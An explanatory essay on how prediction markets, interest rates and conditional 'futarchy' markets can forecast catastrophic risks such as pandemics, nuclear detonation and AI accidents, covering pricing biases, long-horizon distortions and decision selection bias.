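# Using financial markets to forecast catastrophic risks and pay for reducing them

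## What a market price can say about a disaster

Financial instruments can help people forecast and manage large dangers such as a pandemic, a great earthquake or an accident with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When people trade on a danger, others can use the price to try to work out how likely the traders think it is. Financial instruments can also provide money for prevention beforehand or for victims afterwards.

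Prediction markets are meant to reveal what people believe through trade in event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Bets that the parties settle before the event have the same purpose, as do attempts to infer from interest rates what investors expect of AI. Catastrophe bonds, compulsory insurance and bonds that fund prevention are mainly ways to move money, though the price of a catastrophe bond also carries some information about hurricanes. An instrument can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. Government bond prices may contain information about what investors expect of AI without funding any safety research. If a law required AI developers to buy insurance at a fixed premium, the insurance could compensate victims but reveal nothing about what informed people believe.

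How well markets can forecast a disaster or pay for reducing its risk depends on who is left afterwards. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss that leaves people, courts and markets in existence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a world where AI has seized control for good and humans live on without power. It is hard to guess whether anyone could enforce a contract in such a world.

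A bond is a loan that the lender can sell on. The borrower promises fixed payments on fixed dates, including repayment of the original sum, called the principal. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end, so yields fall when prices rise. A bond that pays $100 in ten years and sells for $70 yields about 3.63% a year. If the price falls to $69, the yield rises to about 3.78%. Traders measure such changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this is a rise of 15 basis points.

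Any promise to pay carries a risk of counterparty default, which means that the person or firm that owes the money does not have it when it is due. The usual protection is collateral, which is money or safe assets that the payer sets aside in advance. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) explains that prediction market contracts are fully collateralised. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it does not, so one of each always pays exactly $1 in total, and that dollar is already held as collateral.

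### How scattered knowledge gets into a price

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and that prices pass the useful part of it between them. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and tin users use less of it, though most of them never learn the cause and don't need to.

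The same mechanism can work for disasters. Suppose a contract that pays $100 if a certain dam fails this year trades at $2, and an engineer who has seen cracks in the dam thinks the chance of failure is 10%. Each contract is worth about $10 to her, so she buys, which pushes the price up until the contract is no longer a bargain. Everyone else now sees a higher price, though they know nothing about the engineer or the cracks.

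The efficient market hypothesis holds that this kind of competition makes prices always "fully reflect" available information. *Eugene Fama* (Cochrane, 2013) quotes this definition, which the economist Eugene Fama gave in 1970. If the hypothesis is right, nobody can predict price movements from what is already known, and simple trading rules should fail, which they mostly do. It does not imply that markets foresee crashes. The hypothesis also cannot be tested by itself. Investors pay less for riskier assets, so a price may look wrong only because the observer has misjudged how investors price risk. Nor can the hypothesis be strictly true, because if prices already reflected all information, nobody would earn anything by going to look at the dam.

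When the space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, share prices pointed to the company responsible for the failed part the same day. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines the shares of the four main shuttle contractors. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, closed down 11.86%, while Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell lost between 2 and 3.3%. The official commission took more than four months to conclude that the seals in the boosters had failed in the cold. Morton Thiokol also depended more on the space agency NASA, which accounted for 18% of its sales against 9 to 12% for the others, but Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. They also find that the $200 million the company lost in market value was close to what the accident eventually cost it. They could not identify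 who had done the informed trading.

One case cannot establish how markets behave in general, and the conditions here were favorable. Engineers at the company and at NASA already knew about the problem with the seals. The shares traded heavily, the cause was going to become public within months, and everyone who sold early was still alive to benefit.

### What traders need before they will correct a price

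Without those conditions, the engineer at the dam may not trade. One obstacle is that she needs capital. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of a trader who finds the same German bond future selling for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. The trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down a deposit of 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks, even though the wider price gap makes the trade more attractive. A trader without the cash must close at a loss. Most such traders also manage other people's money, and clients who see only the losses may withdraw their funds just when the mispricing is at its worst. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that arbitrage is least effective at correcting prices in extreme circumstances, which is a problem for anyone hoping to learn about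 disasters from prices. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) adds another obstacle, the cost of short-selling, which means borrowing an asset and selling it to profit from a fall in its price.

Even an obvious pricing error can last longer than traders can keep betting against it. Franzoni (2026), in lecture notes, cites a study of 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a company's shares were worth less than its stake in another listed firm. In about 30% of them, the gap never closed in the way a trader would have needed, because a bankruptcy, takeover or delisting came first. In the rest, the time the gap took to close varied widely.

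A prediction market price can misstate a small probability because buyers' money is locked up until the contract settles. On Polymarket, the NO side of "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around $0.96 for months, which would imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming if read literally. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) attributes the gap to the delay, because a buyer at $0.96 earns about 4.2% but gives up the interest the money could have earned elsewhere for most of a year. Gebele and Matthes model the price as the expected payoff multiplied by a discount that grows with the time to settlement. Correcting for that discount removed 48 to 88% of the tendency of near-certain contracts to trade at lower prices when settlement was further away. The estimate is probably somewhat high, since some of those contracts must have carried real doubt. Still, a gap of 4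 cents is large enough to hide a disaster's yearly probability of 1 or 2%. Paying interest on the locked money narrows the gap.

The remaining condition is that the trader can collect the winnings. *AGI and the EMH*, an essay on AI and interest rates, points out that anyone who thinks markets underrate AI could borrow cheaply now or bet on rising rates. But either trade rewards only people who can hold it long enough and live to spend the money.

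### From a price to a probability

Suppose all those conditions hold. The price of a contract on a disaster is still not the probability of the disaster, because a dollar is not worth the same in every future. Asset-pricing theory puts this in one line, which Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, derives from an investor's choice between spending now and spending later:

price = E[*m* × *x*]

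Here *x* is the payoff, E is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures, and *m* is the stochastic discount factor, which is the weight investors put on a dollar in a given future. This weight is high in futures where they are poor, because an extra dollar helps them more, and low in futures where they are rich.

Suppose a contract pays $100 if a disaster strikes, and the chance of disaster is 2%. If we ignore interest, *m*, the value investors place on an extra dollar in each outcome, averages 1. If the disaster leaves investors no poorer than usual, the contract is worth 0.02 × 1 × $100, or $2, and the price matches the probability. If the disaster makes them so much poorer that an extra dollar is worth three times the average, the contract is worth 0.02 × 3 × $100, or $6. Someone who read that price as a probability would put the chance of disaster at 6%.

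That 6% is the risk-neutral probability, which is read directly from the price. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) describes such probabilities as rescaled prices, which need not match real frequencies. The price fixes only the product of chance and weight, so the contract would cost six dollars with a 6% chance and a weight of 1, a 2% chance and a weight of 3, or a 1% chance and a weight of 6. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study that uses inflation contracts on the exchange Kalshi, lists trading fees, thin trading, stale quotes and differences of opinion among traders as other factors that make prices harder to interpret.

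A weight of 3 is not outlandish. A common assumption in economics is that the value of an extra dollar varies as consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, a model of AI share prices, sets γ at 4 and has an AI breakthrough cut the typical household's consumption by 25%. Apply that γ to the contract above, with a true chance of 2% throughout:

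| Fall in consumption if the disaster strikes | Weight on a dollar then (average = 1) | Price of the $100 contract |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $2 |
| 10% | 1.5 | $3 |
| 25% | 3 | $6 |
| 50% | 12 | $25 |
| Nobody survives | 0 | $0 |

So the price overstates the danger more as the loss grows, then drops to zero in the last row. An observer who knew the right γ could correct the distortion in every other row, but nobody knows it. Cochrane calculates that γ would have to be about 50 for this kind of model to explain the returns on American shares over half a century. With that value, the contract in the 25% row would sell for almost the full $100. Either people are far more afraid of risk than they seem, or shareholders were lucky, or the model is missing something important. The distortion is small for a disaster that barely affects total consumption, which is another reason the Challenger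 case was easy.

Someone who wants insurance may be glad to pay $6 for a contract that returns $2 on average, because the $100 arrives when it is most needed. All insurance works this way. Cochrane's example is the cheque that comes when your house burns down. The extra $4 compensates the seller for agreeing to pay out in bad times. It makes the price overstate the disaster's probability, but the contract still works as insurance, provided the seller can pay. If the disaster would also bankrupt half the sellers, and they had put up no collateral, the expected payoff and the price would both halve.

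A contract that pays out after human extinction, the last row of the table, serves neither purpose. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that human investors presumably place no value on payments made after extinction, so the stochastic discount factor there is zero. The contract is then worth nothing whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 60%. (The power formula gives an infinite weight at zero consumption, but it assumes the investor is still alive.) Andrews and Farboodi add that the weight could also be zero in an economy so rich that everybody can have whatever they want.

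Many real contracts would cover both survivable and unsurvivable outcomes, and their prices could fall on news that the danger is worse than traders had thought. Suppose the 2% chance of disaster refers to an AI accident that people are expected to survive, with a weight of 3, so the contract costs $6. Traders then learn that nobody would survive in half of those cases. Only the survivable half still counts toward the price, which falls to $3.

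Andrews and Farboodi show that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on beliefs about futures in which money still has value, so comparing the contract with another such asset does not reveal the chance of extinction. The price of a single safe bond is more informative, because the bond is worth less today if there is a higher chance that nobody will be there to receive the payment. This is one reason economists look to interest rates for signs of existential risk. A market can price extinction directly only if the money changes hands before the event.

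## Prediction markets on disasters that people survive

An ordinary event contract can work for a disaster that leaves exchanges and courts in place, because somebody can still check what happened and pay the winners. The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms.

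### From the question to the payout

An event contract needs a question, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?" pays YES holders if the Second Coming occurs by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Under the rule, which appears in Accrue's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*, "a consensus of credible sources" decides the answer. That wording is vague, but nobody expects the answer to be unclear. A contract on pandemic deaths would have to specify whose count to use, which deaths qualify and what happens if officials revise the figure after the deadline.

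Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket use an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, a trader could buy YES at 32 cents or NO at 72 cents. A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could offer 30 cents and wait for someone to accept. Kalshi displayed the chance as 28%, the price of the last trade, but buying YES immediately cost at least 32 cents. Only $33.60 worth was for sale at that price, with another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Kalshi prices in the study were whole numbers of cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on a disaster with a 0.2% chance could not trade below 1 cent, five times its probability.

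After the event, winners wait for the exchange to confirm the outcome. Gebele and Matthes explain that on Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody disputes it within two hours. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, UMA. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, these holders have two reasons to vote honestly. Those who vote with the majority gain at the expense of the others, and UMA loses value if people stop trusting the verdicts. This usually works, though seemingly simple questions sometimes lead to long disputes.

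Deaths can also complicate the payout. Kalshi ran a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power, and it drew more than $54 million in trades, according to Gizmodo's *Polymarket Decides Incentivizing a Nuclear Detonation Might Be a Bad Idea*. When Khamenei was killed in 2026, Kalshi did not pay YES holders the full dollar the contract seemed to promise. US rules forbid contracts that let traders profit directly from a death, so Kalshi settled their positions at the last price before the news and refunded anyone who had bought later. If traders expect the same treatment after a deadly disaster, they have less reason to bet on one, and the price will be too low.

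### A market maker with a sponsor

An order book is useless if nobody posts offers, which is likely for an obscure danger. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed the market scoring rule to solve this problem. A sponsor funds a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. If only one person trades, the program pays that person for an accurate estimate. If many people trade, it acts as a market maker between them.

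The version in common use is logarithmic, and Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out its advantages. It rests on a cost function:

C = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

Here *n* is the number of possible outcomes, *q*₁ is the number of shares in outcome 1 that the program has sold so far, and *b* is a constant that the sponsor chooses. Traders pay the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of an outcome is its term divided by the sum in brackets, so the prices add up to $1. It takes more money to move a price when *b* is larger.

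If a trader moves an outcome's price from *p* to *p*′ and that outcome occurs, the trader makes *b* ln(*p*′/*p*). The profits of successive traders add up, so the sponsor's loss depends only on that outcome's opening and closing prices, not on how many people trade. If all *n* outcomes open at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*. For a YES/NO question with *b* at $10,000, the maximum loss is $6,931.

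A disaster contract would more sensibly open near the best available estimate, but this raises the sponsor's maximum loss. If YES opens at 1 cent, that loss is *b* ln 100, or about $46,000. The reward for research is still small. If someone discovers that the chance of disaster is really 2%, moving the price there takes 7,033 YES shares, which cost $102 and are worth $141 on average, for an expected profit of $39. Someone who discovers that a 50% event really has a 60% chance can expect to make $201. A sponsor who wants careful work on rare dangers must therefore choose a very large *b*.

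### How accurate the prices are

Prediction markets did well in the 2024 US elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares them with forecasting models built on polls. In the presidential race, every market forecast was more accurate than every poll-based model, and Kalshi also beat all the models in the state and Senate races. Kalshi did less well on the House of Representatives. Its markets on individual districts ran for only six days, attracted little money and were less accurate. On which party would control the House, a trader who relied on the forecast from the polling site FiveThirtyEight would have made 32 cents per dollar betting against Kalshi. All these results come from one election, in which the races tended to swing together, so they amount to fewer independent tests than the number of races suggests.

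Larger samples make it possible to test calibration, or whether events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time. Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts between 2021 and April 2025. Events with higher prices happened more often, and the average error shrank each day as closing approached. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on both exchanges and found that prices more than a month ahead are too close to 50%. This is true of political contracts at nearly every horizon. When a political contract trades at 70 cents a week before it ends, the event has about an 83% chance of happening.

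Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not close to expiry. Contracts that paid only if several teams won were overpriced relative to the separate contracts on each team, and the overpricing grew with the number of teams. Contracts on disasters that require several safeguards to fail at once might be overpriced in the same way, although sports fans may have their own reasons for buying such bets.

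Le left out prices below 5 cents, where most disaster contracts should trade. In betting markets, cheap contracts on unlikely outcomes usually lose buyers more per dollar than expensive ones do, a pattern known as favorite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. Becker analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* and found that contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. YES at 1 cent had an expected loss of 41%, so it won about 0.6% of the time, while NO at 1 cent had an expected gain of 23%. Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* and likewise found that people buy too much YES in markets that mostly end in NO. YES normally means the disaster happens, so this habit would make disasters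 look too likely.

The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts up to March 2026. Buyers of contracts below 5 cents lost 17.9% of all the money they spent, but only about 0.5% when every contract counted equally. They gained 8% when related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, were grouped into events and every event counted equally. The losses were concentrated in events that attracted a lot of money or contained many contracts. For purchases below 10 cents, the loss on all money spent was 19.3%, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Applying a fixed discount to every cheap contract would therefore be a mistake.

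Bürgi and colleagues show that a mild misjudgment can produce the Kalshi pattern. In their preferred model, the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so they think a 1% chance is 5.4%. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that professionals have not removed the bias because the markets are small, individual bets are risky and few people knew the bias existed.

None of these studies tests whether markets can price disasters. Crypto and sports, where results arrive constantly, made up 83% of the Polymarket purchases. A track record for rare disasters would take far longer to build. For 100 independent disasters priced at 1 cent each, an implied probability of 1%, the chance that none happens is 37% if the prices are right and still 13% if the true probabilities are twice as high.

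### Why distant, unlikely events are badly priced

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, a safe investment pays 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on money locked in contracts. A dollar in the safe investment grows to $1.48 over the ten years, so a contract is worth buying only if its average payout is at least 1.48 times its price. YES pays 1 cent on average, so it is worth buying only below about 0.7 cents. NO pays 99 cents on average, so it is worth buying only below about 67 cents, which means YES must cost more than about 33 cents. When YES costs between 0.7 and 33 cents, a well-informed trader who plans to hold to the end has no reason to correct the price.

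The same calculation gives narrower ranges for shorter contracts. The last column applies if the exchange pays 3.5% interest on the value of open positions, the price does not change, and holders reinvest the interest at 4%.

| Time to settlement | Lowest price of YES | Highest price, no interest | Highest price, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 cents | 4.8 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 2 years | 0.92 cents | 8.5 cents | 2.0 cents |
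| 5 years | 0.82 cents | 18.6 cents | 3.6 cents |
| 10 years | 0.68 cents | 33 cents | 6.6 cents |

The true chance is 1% in every row. The ranges lie almost entirely above it because betting against an unlikely event ties up nearly a dollar to earn a few cents, while betting on it ties up almost nothing. A trader can take a profit before the market resolves, but only if someone else will pay more than the trader did.

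Contracts on the Second Coming show that prices can move even when there is no real uncertainty about the outcome. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports about $3.3 million in bets on the 2025 contract, where NO cost around 96 cents for months. CoinDesk's *Odds of Jesus Christ appearing in 2026 double, beating return on bitcoin* (2026) reports that the price of YES in the 2026 contract more than doubled between early January and 8 February, to about 4 cents. By about June it had fallen to 2.1 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*. No news about the Second Coming explains these moves. A 2-cent change in a contract on a major earthquake might also reflect no new information, but people would probably read it as a warning.

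Buying YES can even be sensible. Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, suggests that buyers expect other traders to run short of cash later and sell their NO shares cheaply, which would raise the price of YES. As late as June 2024, Polymarket prices implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, while Neyman puts the chance closer to 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe 16% annualised return to keep their cash free for other bets.

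The obvious fix is to pay interest on stakes. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on both cash and open positions in October 2024, and its help page listed a rate of 3.5% in March 2026. Polymarket began paying interest in September 2025. It pays 4% from its own treasury, but only on selected events. In March 2026 these were mostly elections and whether national leaders would leave office, and they did not include the Second Coming. Both companies can change their rates at any time, so someone who buys a ten-year contract cannot count on ten years of interest.

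Some evidence suggests that interest helps. Gebele and Matthes find that nearly certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, though the exchanges also differ in their users and fees. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated markets in which AI language models traded contracts with known true probabilities. Lengthening the contracts from four days to two years shifted prices by only 0.72 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in an earlier study of real markets on Intrade. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth invested in the market from 17% to 62%. Language models may be more patient and consistent than human gamblers, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

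Polymarket can also release some of the locked money. When several contracts cover mutually exclusive outcomes, a trader who holds NO on many of them can exchange most of the position for cash, because at most one of those bets can lose. Ten contracts on different death tolls for the decade's worst pandemic could work this way. Each contract's price would then be less distorted, but their combined price would not improve much. "No pandemic" could still trade at 67 cents when its fair price was 99, so the ten death-toll contracts would together trade at 33 cents instead of 1.

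Even paying traders full interest on their locked capital would not make distant forecasts good. Gebele and Matthes measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the price and an outcome of 0 or 1, so lower is better. The score was 0.032 for contracts within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for those more than 180 days away. Correcting for locked capital improved these scores by less than 1%, so most of the error came from ordinary uncertainty about the future.

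### Polymarket's nuclear detonation contracts

Gizmodo reports that Polymarket had allowed bets on a nuclear detonation since at least 2023. No country set off a nuclear weapon in 2023, 2024 or 2025, so YES was a losing bet in all three years. Those results are weak evidence about whether the prices were reasonable, because the chance of three years without a detonation is 97% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 47% if it is 22%.

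The figure of 22% comes from the 2026 contract "Nuclear weapon detonation by...?", which had deadlines of 31 March, 30 June and the end of the year. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports that on 3 March, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, Polymarket posted on social media that the market showed a 22% chance of a detonation that year. Critics objected that the contract could reward people with secret military information or give officials a stake in an attack. Polymarket deleted the post and took down the market.

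The Block found a saved copy of the page that showed at least $650,000 in trading volume, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* gives close to $1 million. Both figures may be right, since The Block's is a minimum from an earlier snapshot. 404 Media also reports that the market was up for only a few hours that Tuesday before Polymarket "archived" it, which removed the public record, although many older bets remain on the site.

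Locked capital explains little of the 22%. With ten months to go and 4% interest available elsewhere, anyone who put the chance below about 19% could expect to earn more by buying NO at 78 cents. Perhaps traders were frightened enough to believe the 22%. They may also have doubted that Polymarket would let the contract run, or sceptics may have had too little time and money to bring the price down. A price that lasted a few hours in the first days of a war is weak evidence about the risk over a whole year, and because Polymarket removed the market, nobody could see where the price would have settled.

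### Contracts on AI incidents

With AI accidents, it is also hard to decide what an AI caused. *The curve of AI death*, an essay by a user of the play-money site Manifold, introduces markets on AI-caused deaths at different scales and argues that they are more informative than Manifold's markets on human extinction, which "trade more like opinion polls". Delay is still a problem with play money, because users can earn more play money elsewhere than by betting against a distant disaster.

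A reader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, and the author had not decided. The author would be less inclined to count it if people at the laboratory had plainly blundered or its safety record was poor, and more inclined if the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the virus was. These considerations are sensible, but traders cannot look up the answers. If such a pandemic has a 2% chance and traders think the author is equally likely to rule either way, the contract is worth 1 cent. The price could double if the author said such a pandemic would count, even though the danger had not changed.

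*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, describes a real-money version with 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. People who dismiss AI and people who exaggerate it would have to bet money on their opinions. The essay also suggests tying funds to the forecasts. For example, a donor might promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack caused over $1 billion in damage, and release the money earlier if the forecast probability of such an attack reached 5%, 50% or 75%.

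Financial damage is easier to count than AI-caused deaths, though someone must still decide whether an attack was "AI-enabled". The 5% threshold is a bigger worry because a ten-year contract that pays no interest could trade at 5 cents when the true chance is 1%, and the donor would then release the money unnecessarily. A sponsor's $1 million would also buy less research than one might expect. If the sponsor risked that sum through Hanson's logarithmic rule in a market that opened at 1 cent, someone who discovered that the true chance was 2% would earn about $850 on average. The essay concludes that there are more efficient ways to spend $100 million on AI forecasting.

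### Betting on near misses

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong doubts that markets would correct people's mistakes about one-off disasters, even if the winners could collect. Armstrong argues that people who overestimate the danger and bet on it lose money steadily, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Suppose the true chance is 1% a year and YES sells for half a cent. There is a 74% chance that the disaster doesn't happen for 30 years. In that case, everyone who bet against it has made money every year, while a trader who judged the odds correctly and bought YES has lost every time and may well have given up.

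This pushes prices down, whereas locked-up capital and traders' preference for longshots push them up. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for rare disasters, because studies of market accuracy cover events that happen often enough for traders to learn from their mistakes.

Armstrong's remedy is to bet on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or the number of accidents at nuclear and biological facilities. These events are survivable and recur, so traders who underestimate the risk lose money as regularly as those who overestimate it. Locking up traders' capital also distorts the prices of these bets less. A bet on a near miss with a 20% chance of happening within a year should trade between about 19 and 23 cents even if the exchange pays no interest.

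The market then gives a good estimate of the chance of a near miss, but forecasters still have to infer the chance of the disaster from it. *The curve of AI death* suggests doing this by assuming that AI accidents follow a power law, as the essay says plagues and wars do. Each tenfold increase in deaths would then divide the probability by the same factor. Suppose traders give a 10% chance to an AI accident that kills at least 100 people. If the factor is 2, the chance of an accident that kills at least 10 million is about 0.3%, and if it is 3, about 0.04%. Markets on accidents of several sizes would help to estimate the factor, but a small error in it compounds with each tenfold increase in deaths.

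The power law may also be wrong for AI. Some people expect a few deaths from self-driving cars and some costly hacking, followed within a few years by the death of everyone. The essay argues that their arguments are too speculative to outweigh the pattern from other disasters. If they are right, low prices on small AI accidents would not mean that the risk of extinction is low.

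## Markets on whether a policy would lower the risk

A government deciding whether to license AI developers needs two forecasts of AI incidents, one with the licensing law and one without it, so a single price is not enough even if it is accurate. Conditional contracts are meant to supply both forecasts. Suppose an exchange lists two contracts on whether AI will cause an incident with over $10 billion in damage. One contract counts only if the law passes, and the other only if it fails. If the law passes, a trader who paid 6 cents for YES in the first contract gets $1 if the incident happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the law fails, the exchange cancels the bet and returns the 6 cents. If the first contract trades at 6 cents and the second at 12, the law seems to halve the risk.

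The same estimates can come from ordinary contracts. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, split a dollar into four assets, one for each combination of whether US troops move and whether there is a war, so exactly one pays out. In the licensing case, if "law and incident" costs 1.2 cents and "law" costs 20 cents, the chance of an incident given the law is 1.2/20, or 6%.

Hanson has also proposed that governments choose their policies by such comparisons, a system called futarchy. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a 2025 newsletter from the play-money site, describes a process in which voters decide what they want and how to measure it, anyone may bet on which policy would deliver it, and the government adopts the policy with the best market price.

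### When bad news passes the law

Suppose there is a 20% chance of alarming news about AI before the vote. Without the law, the chance of a major incident is 40% after such news and 5% otherwise. The law would halve both figures. In 1,000 possible futures, there would be 120 incidents if the law never passed and 60 if it always did. If legislators decided by tossing a coin, the contracts would trade at 12 and 6 cents, and comparing them would correctly show that the law halves the risk.

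But legislators are more likely to pass the law when they are frightened. Suppose they pass it 80% of the time after alarming news and 5% of the time otherwise.

| | Futures with the law | Incidents | Futures without the law | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming news | 160 | 32 | 40 | 16 |
| No alarming news | 40 | 1 | 760 | 38 |
| Total | 200 | 33 | 800 | 54 |

An incident now follows in 16.5% of cases with the law and 6.75% of cases without it, so the contracts trade at 16.5 and 6.75 cents. These prices suggest that the law more than doubles the risk, when it actually halves it. The traders have still priced the contracts correctly, and anyone who sold the contract for the case with the law at 6 cents would lose money on average.

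The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), compares such prices to studies of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. In a similar example from Dynomight, if a US president declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would think nuclear war more likely partly because the declaration showed that the president was in an aggressive mood and might make other dangerous decisions.

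### The argument over futarchy

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a 2025 reply to Dynomight, he argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. The remedy is to read the prices just before an announced decision, once the news is out. In the licensing example, the prices would then correctly show the law halving the risk, at 20 cents with the law and 40 without it after alarming news, or 2.5 and 5 cents otherwise.

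That works only if traders know what the legislators know. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, but a government may hold secret reports from AI companies that it does not want reflected in a public price. Laws also take months to negotiate, so there may be no single moment of decision. Hanson suggests a new market before each possible decision in such cases, with "wait" as a third option.

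Dynomight argues that the bias can persist even when market prices determine the choice. In the example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and cancels bets on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but coin B is the better bet if traders may learn which way it lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and its buyers will win, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

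When the Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market, traders bid coin B up to around 90%. The truth came out a day before the close, so the final prices were right. Dynomight then devised a version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth comes out. Coin B should then trade at about 74 cents until one of these happens, so an immediate close would select the worse coin. The mistake could be much larger than one percentage point, because under the same rules a coin with only a 43% chance of always landing heads would still trade above coin A.

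Hanson accepts that both markets give biased prices but thinks real institutions can avoid such timing. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also argues that the problem is rare, since prices favored the wrong decision about dismissing a chief executive only under particular correlations. This is less reassuring for laws on catastrophic risk, because legislators often act in response to news that a disaster has become more likely.

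A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that traders can take a market's approval of a policy as a sign that conditions are bad. If they believe that a government bailout wins approval only when a crisis is near, they will expect worse outcomes with the bailout than without it. The same could happen with a licensing law. According to the essay, the effect would be strongest when each trader knows little, which is also when pooling their knowledge would help most. But the essay's model assumes that approval is correlated with good or bad conditions and does not derive this from how traders behave, so it cannot show how common the problem would be.

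### What random choice would cost

Making some decisions at random helps a market separate cause from correlation, as it does in a randomised trial. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that randomness is also needed to stop forecasters from profiting by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, the solar bets are void and the expert earns nothing. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment,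 and the expert can expect a reward for having been right about it.

The solution is to give every option some chance of selection and to pay more for forecasts about unlikely options. If the decision maker chooses option *a* with probability *d*ₐ, the forecaster's usual score for that option is divided by *d*ₐ. The expected payment is then

Σ *d*ₐ × (*s*ₐ / *d*ₐ) = Σ *s*ₐ

where *s*ₐ is the expected score for the forecast about option *a*, and Σ adds up the options. The probabilities cancel, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision and do best by being honest about every option. (This holds for forecasters who think only about their current forecast. Someone who plans to trade again may still bluff.)

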